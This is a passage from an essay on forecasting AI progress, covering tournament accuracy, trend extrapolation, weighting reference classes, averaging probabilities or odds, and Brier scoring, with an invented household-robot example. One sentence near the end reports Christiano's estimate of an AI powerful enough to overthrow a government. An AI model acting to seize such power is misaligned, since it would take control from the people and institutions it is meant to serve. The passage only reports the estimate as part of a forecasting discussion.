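Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who assume little will change should do well on such questions, but AI was the exception.

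### Extending the trend instead

Hadshar also tested a model of AI timelines with the tournament's forecasts in place of measured trends. Epoch AI, a research group, built the model, which is similar to Cotra's but doesn't use the brain to estimate how much computation AI will need. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's trends and 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers.

The largest difference came from spending on the biggest training runs. Epoch's range for growth was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%. The two ranges are not fully comparable, because the superforecasters' range was an average up to 2050 and spending can't grow at Epoch's rates for that long. But the superforecasters also started too low. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million. One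 explanation for the low forecasts was that companies might be "about to come to their senses" and spend less.

The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve by 23% to 58% a year, and Epoch's range was 62% to 350%. Alexander later reported a rate of 200%, well inside Epoch's range. Epoch had access to research published after the tournament closed, so some of its advantage came from timing.

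A trend might also have predicted the Olympiad result. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Three doublings from 20 minutes give 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes that Olympiad contestants have per problem. A commenter objected that nobody had made this prediction beforehand. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and its time-horizon trend did not exist in 2022, so this is weak evidence against the tournament's forecasters.

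Forecasts made in advance are better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of 421 people, most of whom had found it through an AI newsletter or social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast these results for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
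|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

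The benchmark forecasts were good, although some respondents had help from news of a much stronger model. OpenAI announced it around the time the survey opened, and it raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, where some respondents had reasoned from the test's difficulty without extending the trend in its scores.

Extending the trend produced revenue forecasts that were too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. The starting figure was also out of date, though tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19 billion.

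People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was also almost unrelated to a person's views on long-run risks. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little reason to trust someone's date for AGI.

### Newer forecasts from experts and superforecasters

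In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most early forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the panel's median forecasts in August and September 2025 were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. People had solved one of these problems in the 25 years since the list appeared. At that average rate, the chances of people solving another by those dates would be 9%, 19% and 46%. The panel's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were close to this base rate for human mathematicians.

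Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped run the panel, explained his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He thought a rate of one solution in 25 years was too generous, because the seven problems had been open for about a century on average. One solution in 700 problem-years implies about a 4% chance that one of the remaining six would be solved by 2030. Yet he answered 40%, mainly because Demis Hassabis had said that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. About a year after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six.

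Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but he may still score well. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication, so on his reading the question can't resolve as "yes" by 2027. A forecaster who foresaw the breakthrough but ignored the waiting period will score worse.

Other groups were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd cites this survey in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and admits to having given a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. In June 2026 the median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required independent work by the AI and a peer-reviewed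 paper.

The panel was also too cautious about time horizons. In April and May 2026 it forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked on track in October.

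Todd's earlier forecasts were less successful. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes the error to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. Todd chose which forecasts to review, so his article is weaker evidence than the tournament's scoring, but it shows that a forecaster who follows trends still has to decide where the trend begins.

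Superforecasters have also had to forecast when AI would overtake them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on the same kinds of questions. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) extrapolated the trend in AI performance to project that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to pull ahead in 2028 (discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). By July 2026, the institute was reporting that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

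Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that result, pointing out that the superforecasters' score dates from 2024, so AI systems are competing with an old one. A live contest gives some support to both sides. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was far too small to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

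### Where caution was right

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd found no large effects as of October 2026. Anyone who assumed the economy would change as fast as benchmark scores would have been badly wrong. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

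A cautious forecast also looks reasonable for driverless cars so far. Robotaxis provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year and forecast 2.2% for 2027. He reasoned that a company has to build cars and satisfy regulators city by city, however good its software is. The median expert forecast 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. Between October 2024 and February 2026, Waymo's weekly rides grew at slightly more than 100% a year. If that continues, Mayland's forecast will be closer than the median expert's.

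### Explaining the misses

Forecasters made some of their errors by choosing the wrong past cases. The rate at which people solve famous problems was a poor guide once AI could work on them, and a list of failed predictions about AI doesn't show what current systems can do. Forecasts based on measured trends were usually better, but they were also too low when progress sped up, so choosing better cases would have reduced the errors but not eliminated them.

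A lack of AI knowledge is a weaker explanation. AI experts did better than superforecasters in 2022, but on the newer panel the two groups' median forecasts were almost identical for the Millennium problems (20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters by 2030) and for time horizons. The researchers whose median forecast was 2054 had all published at leading AI conferences.

There is better evidence that forecasters updated too slowly. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that 2021 forecasts of performance on MATH and MMLU had proved far too low by the summer of 2022. The tournament was running at the time, and its participants still underestimated progress on the same two benchmarks. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also repeatedly moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups it reviewed had shortened their estimates, and Sarma and colleagues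 cite a survey in which researchers' median estimate for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in about a year. If forecasters had been using all the available evidence, their errors should not have been so predictable.

Superforecasters seem to be changing their minds about AI faster than experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. Their median date for AGI is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

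Bad luck is harder to rule out because the outcomes are closely related. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 according to the experts', so the results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But better language models contributed to all four. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then favor the experts' forecasts by less than 4 to 1.

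The later misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the faster progress that began in 2024 affected nearly all of them. Together they still make it unlikely that the superforecasters were well calibrated about AI in these years. But they can't show that forecasts that start from base rates will keep being too low, because a slowdown could make the next set too high.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.

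## Combining comparisons and scoring the result

Someone who has made several comparisons still needs a single forecast. Forecasters usually look over all the comparisons and settle on a number, but then nobody can tell whether one favorite comparison decided the result. They can prevent this by giving each comparison a written weight, which is their probability that it is the right guide.

### An invented example

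The goal and all the numbers here are invented. A forecaster wants the chance that, by the end of 2030, shops will sell a robot that can do at least 45 of 50 listed household chores in a home it has never been in. One comparison is with machines that took decades to go from a good demonstration to a reliable product, and this slow class gives 2%. The other extends the recent rise in the number of chores robots complete in tests, and this fast trend gives 40%. The forecaster gives the slow class a weight of 0.7 and the fast trend 0.3:

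0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 1.4% + 12% = 13.4%

Doubling the slow class's figure from 2% to 4% would raise the forecast only to 14.8%, while weighting the classes equally would raise it to 21%. Refining the 2% figure would therefore do little to improve the forecast. The weights matter this much because the two classes' figures are so far apart. If the figures were 10% and 14%, the forecast would fall between 10% and 14% whatever the weights.

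In 2027 a robot completes 40 of the 50 chores in a test. The slow class had given such a result a 1% chance, and the fast trend 30%. The forecaster multiplies each comparison's weight by the chance it gave the result, then divides each product by their total so that the new weights add up to one.

| | Slow class | Fast trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance given to the surprise | 1% | 30% | |
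| Weight × chance | 0.007 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| New weight | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1 |

The forecast is now 0.07 × 2% + 0.93 × 40%, or about 37%. It has nearly tripled, although the 2% and the 40% are the same as before. (In practice the test would probably raise those figures too.)

If the surprise had a 10% chance under the slow class, the new weights would be 0.44 and 0.56 and the forecast about 23%. The forecaster should write these chances down before the result is known, because afterward they may be tempted to decide that the result was consistent with a favorite comparison. AI's mathematical results of 2026 were a surprise of this kind, and few people had recorded what their comparisons implied about such results.

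The surprising report may also be wrong. If faulty testing would produce one 5% of the time even when no robot can do the chores, the forecast rises only to 29%.

Uneventful results move the weights much less. A test that shows nothing remarkable has a 99% chance under the slow class and a 70% chance under the fast trend, so each one shifts a little weight to the slow class. It would take about ten such tests to undo the one surprise.

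### Choosing the weights

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly beaten more sophisticated weighting schemes, mostly because of errors in estimating the weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights on the same models have to be surprisingly different before the results differ meaningfully.

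Most of that research concerns models with long records, whereas comparisons for AI often have no record and disagree by a factor of 20. Still, it is a good reason not to worry about whether a weight should be 0.7 or 0.65, and to report the equal-weight result as a check. In the robot example, reporting both 13.4% and 21% shows readers how much the result depends on the forecaster's preference for the slow class.

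### Averaging probabilities or odds

The example averaged probabilities. The main alternative is to average odds by taking their geometric mean. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, and a 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, so with the original weights the result is

(1/49)^0.7 × (2/3)^0.3 ≈ 0.058, or a probability of 5.5%

This is less than half of 13.4%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging odds gives substantial weight to experts who assign an outcome a very low probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which combine to about 3%, whereas averaging the probabilities would give 25%.

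The right choice depends on what the weights mean. If each weight is the chance that its comparison is the right guide, as in the robot example, the rules of probability require averaging the probabilities. Cotra's weighted average of her anchors works the same way. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case for someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

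Averaging odds makes more sense for the considered opinions of several people who each know something the others don't. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, averaging odds gave an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averaging probabilities (lower is better). But giving recent forecasts more weight improved both methods' scores by about 0.015, which is more than the difference between them.

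Averaging odds can also give inconsistent answers when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one forecaster gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Averaging their odds gives the first outcome 75%. If we merge the other two outcomes into "anything else" before averaging, the first outcome gets 68%. Averaging probabilities gives it 67.5% either way. So a forecaster who averages odds could change the estimated chance of AGI by 2030 just by dividing the years after 2030 into more periods.

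### Counting the same evidence twice

Including near-copies of one reference class can shift an average without adding evidence, so it is safer to group comparisons that share a cause and split one weight among the comparisons in each group.

Grouping also affects the grade a forecast receives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, and at 75% when they counted each prediction separately. They preferred the lower figure, but new data had raised it to about 75% by July.

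Overlap is harder to see when the comparisons look different. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used three methods to forecast when AI would take over a leading company's coding. The methods were based on the length of the tasks AI can complete, its effect on programmers' speed, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters considered somewhat encouraging. But all three extend the same few years of rapid progress and could fail together if that progress slowed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated methods.

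Forecasters can also count the same fact twice. Davidson warns that someone who accounted for fast-growing research when choosing a starting chance of AGI shouldn't raise the forecast again for the same growth. Likewise, a forecaster who gave the fast trend a high weight because of the 2026 mathematics results can't then use those results to revise the weights.

### Leaving room for "none of these"

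The weights on the comparisons should add up to less than one, because all the comparisons may be poor guides. If the forecaster in the robot example reserves a weight of 0.1 for that possibility, the other weights shrink to 0.63 and 0.27. The forecast then stays between 12% and 17% for any probability from zero to 50% that the forecaster assigns to the event in the reserved case.

The reserve has a much larger effect after a result that was unlikely under every comparison. If the 2027 test result had a 1% chance under both the slow class and the fast trend, and a 10% chance under the reserve, the reserve's weight would jump from 0.1 to 0.53. Without a reserve, the two comparisons' weights would stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and the forecaster would have no sign that both had failed.

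In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their fastest model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. In one response, they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. In those histories, the median date at which AI could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027.

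That revision is sensible if the model is basically sound, but a result this unexpected is also evidence against the model. METR's estimate was uncertain too, so treating 1.7 as exact makes the revision too large. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Part of the reserve can go to the possibility that nobody will ever reach the goal. Davidson tested a 20% starting weight on AGI being impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With 1/10, the chance falls from 18% to 5.9%, because decades of failure have raised the weight on impossibility to 67%.

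But unknown errors can also make a forecast too late. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. A similar adjustment had worked well for him before. By August 2026, his median was January 2030, and in November he and his colleagues expected AI to replace human researchers, a harder goal, in 2027. If they are right, he should have widened his forecast in both directions.

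### When direct evidence should take over

Comparisons are most useful when nobody can measure progress toward the goal. By late 2025, the AI Futures Project considered benchmark trends better evidence than the human brain for estimating how much computation AGI would need. A direct measure should largely replace a comparison when the measure tracks something close to the goal, we know what value would mean success, and the forecast doesn't extend the trend far beyond the data. The count of chores in the robot example easily meets the first two conditions.

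Measures of progress toward AGI meet these conditions less well. It isn't clear how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can do all of a company's coding, so Lifland and colleagues also tried measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. Their simple version assumes that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speedup of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

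The current speedup is uncertain. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. With the other numbers unchanged, a speedup of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a speedup of 4 gives September 2027. Direct evidence has narrowed the range to less than two years here, but only if the gain keeps doubling at the same rate and 20 is the right threshold. A forecaster who doubts either assumption has reason to keep giving some weight to other comparisons.

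### How much weight slow classes deserve

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He reserves the remaining 25% for after 2045, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly to account for the outside view, since some people he respects expect slow progress. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which also leaves a substantial chance that it takes much longer.

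The best reason to keep some weight on reference classes that predict slow progress is that surprises in one field may be weak evidence about another. A class of driverless cars and other machines that need high reliability never implied that AI would be slow to prove theorems. It might have implied a 10% or higher chance of the 2026 mathematics results, in which case those results should reduce its weight only moderately. Recent surprises also tend to share a cause, so a forecaster who treats each one as independent evidence will abandon the slow class too quickly.

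Other forecasters have moved almost entirely to the fast trend. Patel would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he changed his mind within about three months, largely because of mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Kokotajlo argues that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another over the past decade. That record is also a reference class, and it counts against anyone who names a new obstacle without further argument. However, it includes only obstacles that AI has already overcome, and Kokotajlo himself finds two of the remaining ones plausible: learning continually from experience and learning from less data.

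These forecasts concern different events, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But much of the disagreement comes from what the reference classes that predict slow progress implied about 2026. A class based on how fast mathematicians solve famous problems implied almost no chance of the 2026 results, so it should have almost no weight in new forecasts about mathematics. Those results are much weaker evidence against a class based on how long it takes to make machines reliable, which still deserves substantial weight in forecasts about dependable AI employees.

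### Writing a forecast that someone can score

A forecast should include enough detail for a stranger to decide whether it came true. For the robot example, it could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Shops sell a robot that does at least 45 of the 50 listed chores in an unfamiliar home, as judged by a named testing organization |
| Date | December 31, 2030 |
| Comparisons and weights | Machines that took decades to become reliable, 2%, weight 0.7; trend in chores completed, 40%, weight 0.3 |
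| Shared cause | Slow class: rare failures make a product unusable. Fast trend: better training methods keep adding chores |
| What would count against it | A robot completes 40 chores by the end of 2027; the slow class gives this 1% and the fast trend 30% |
| Forecast | 13.4% |

Real forecasts are often hard to score. The AI Futures Project defines full coding automation as the point when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. No company is likely to face that choice, so people could disagree for years about whether AI has reached that point. The project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a slowdown would make them impossible to score.

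The group does record its revisions well. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 and listed the reasons. One was that he lowered the length of task AI would need to complete from three years to one, because a new model impressed him. With task length doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so readers can see how much of the revision came from judgment.

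Once the date arrives, the forecast gets a Brier score, which is its squared error. If shops are selling the robot by the end of 2030, the 13.4% forecast scores (1 − 0.134)² = 0.75. If they aren't, it scores 0.134² = 0.018. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

A single score is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. If events like this happen 13.4% of the time, forecasts of 13.4% will have an average Brier score of 0.116 and overconfident forecasts of 2% will average 0.129, a difference that only shows up over many questions. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. When an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.98 and 0.998, although the second forecaster thought it ten times less likely. For rare events, the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome is a better score, because every tenfold difference in that probability changes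 it by the same amount.

### Faults to look for

| Fault | How it shows in a finished forecast |
|---|---|
| Hidden weights | The text discusses several comparisons and then gives one number, with no way to recalculate it |
| Double counting | Several methods agree, but they use the same data or depend on the same cause |
| No reserve | The weights on the named comparisons add up to 100% |
| Weights that never change | The forecast is the same before and after a result that the forecaster called surprising |
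| Overreaction | One unconfirmed report moves nearly all the weight |
| Misplaced precision | The forecaster calculates a base rate to two decimal places and chooses the weights by feel |
| Unclear goal | Two people who agree on what happened could disagree about whether the forecast came true |
| No possible counterevidence | Nothing that could happen before the deadline would lower the forecaster's confidence |
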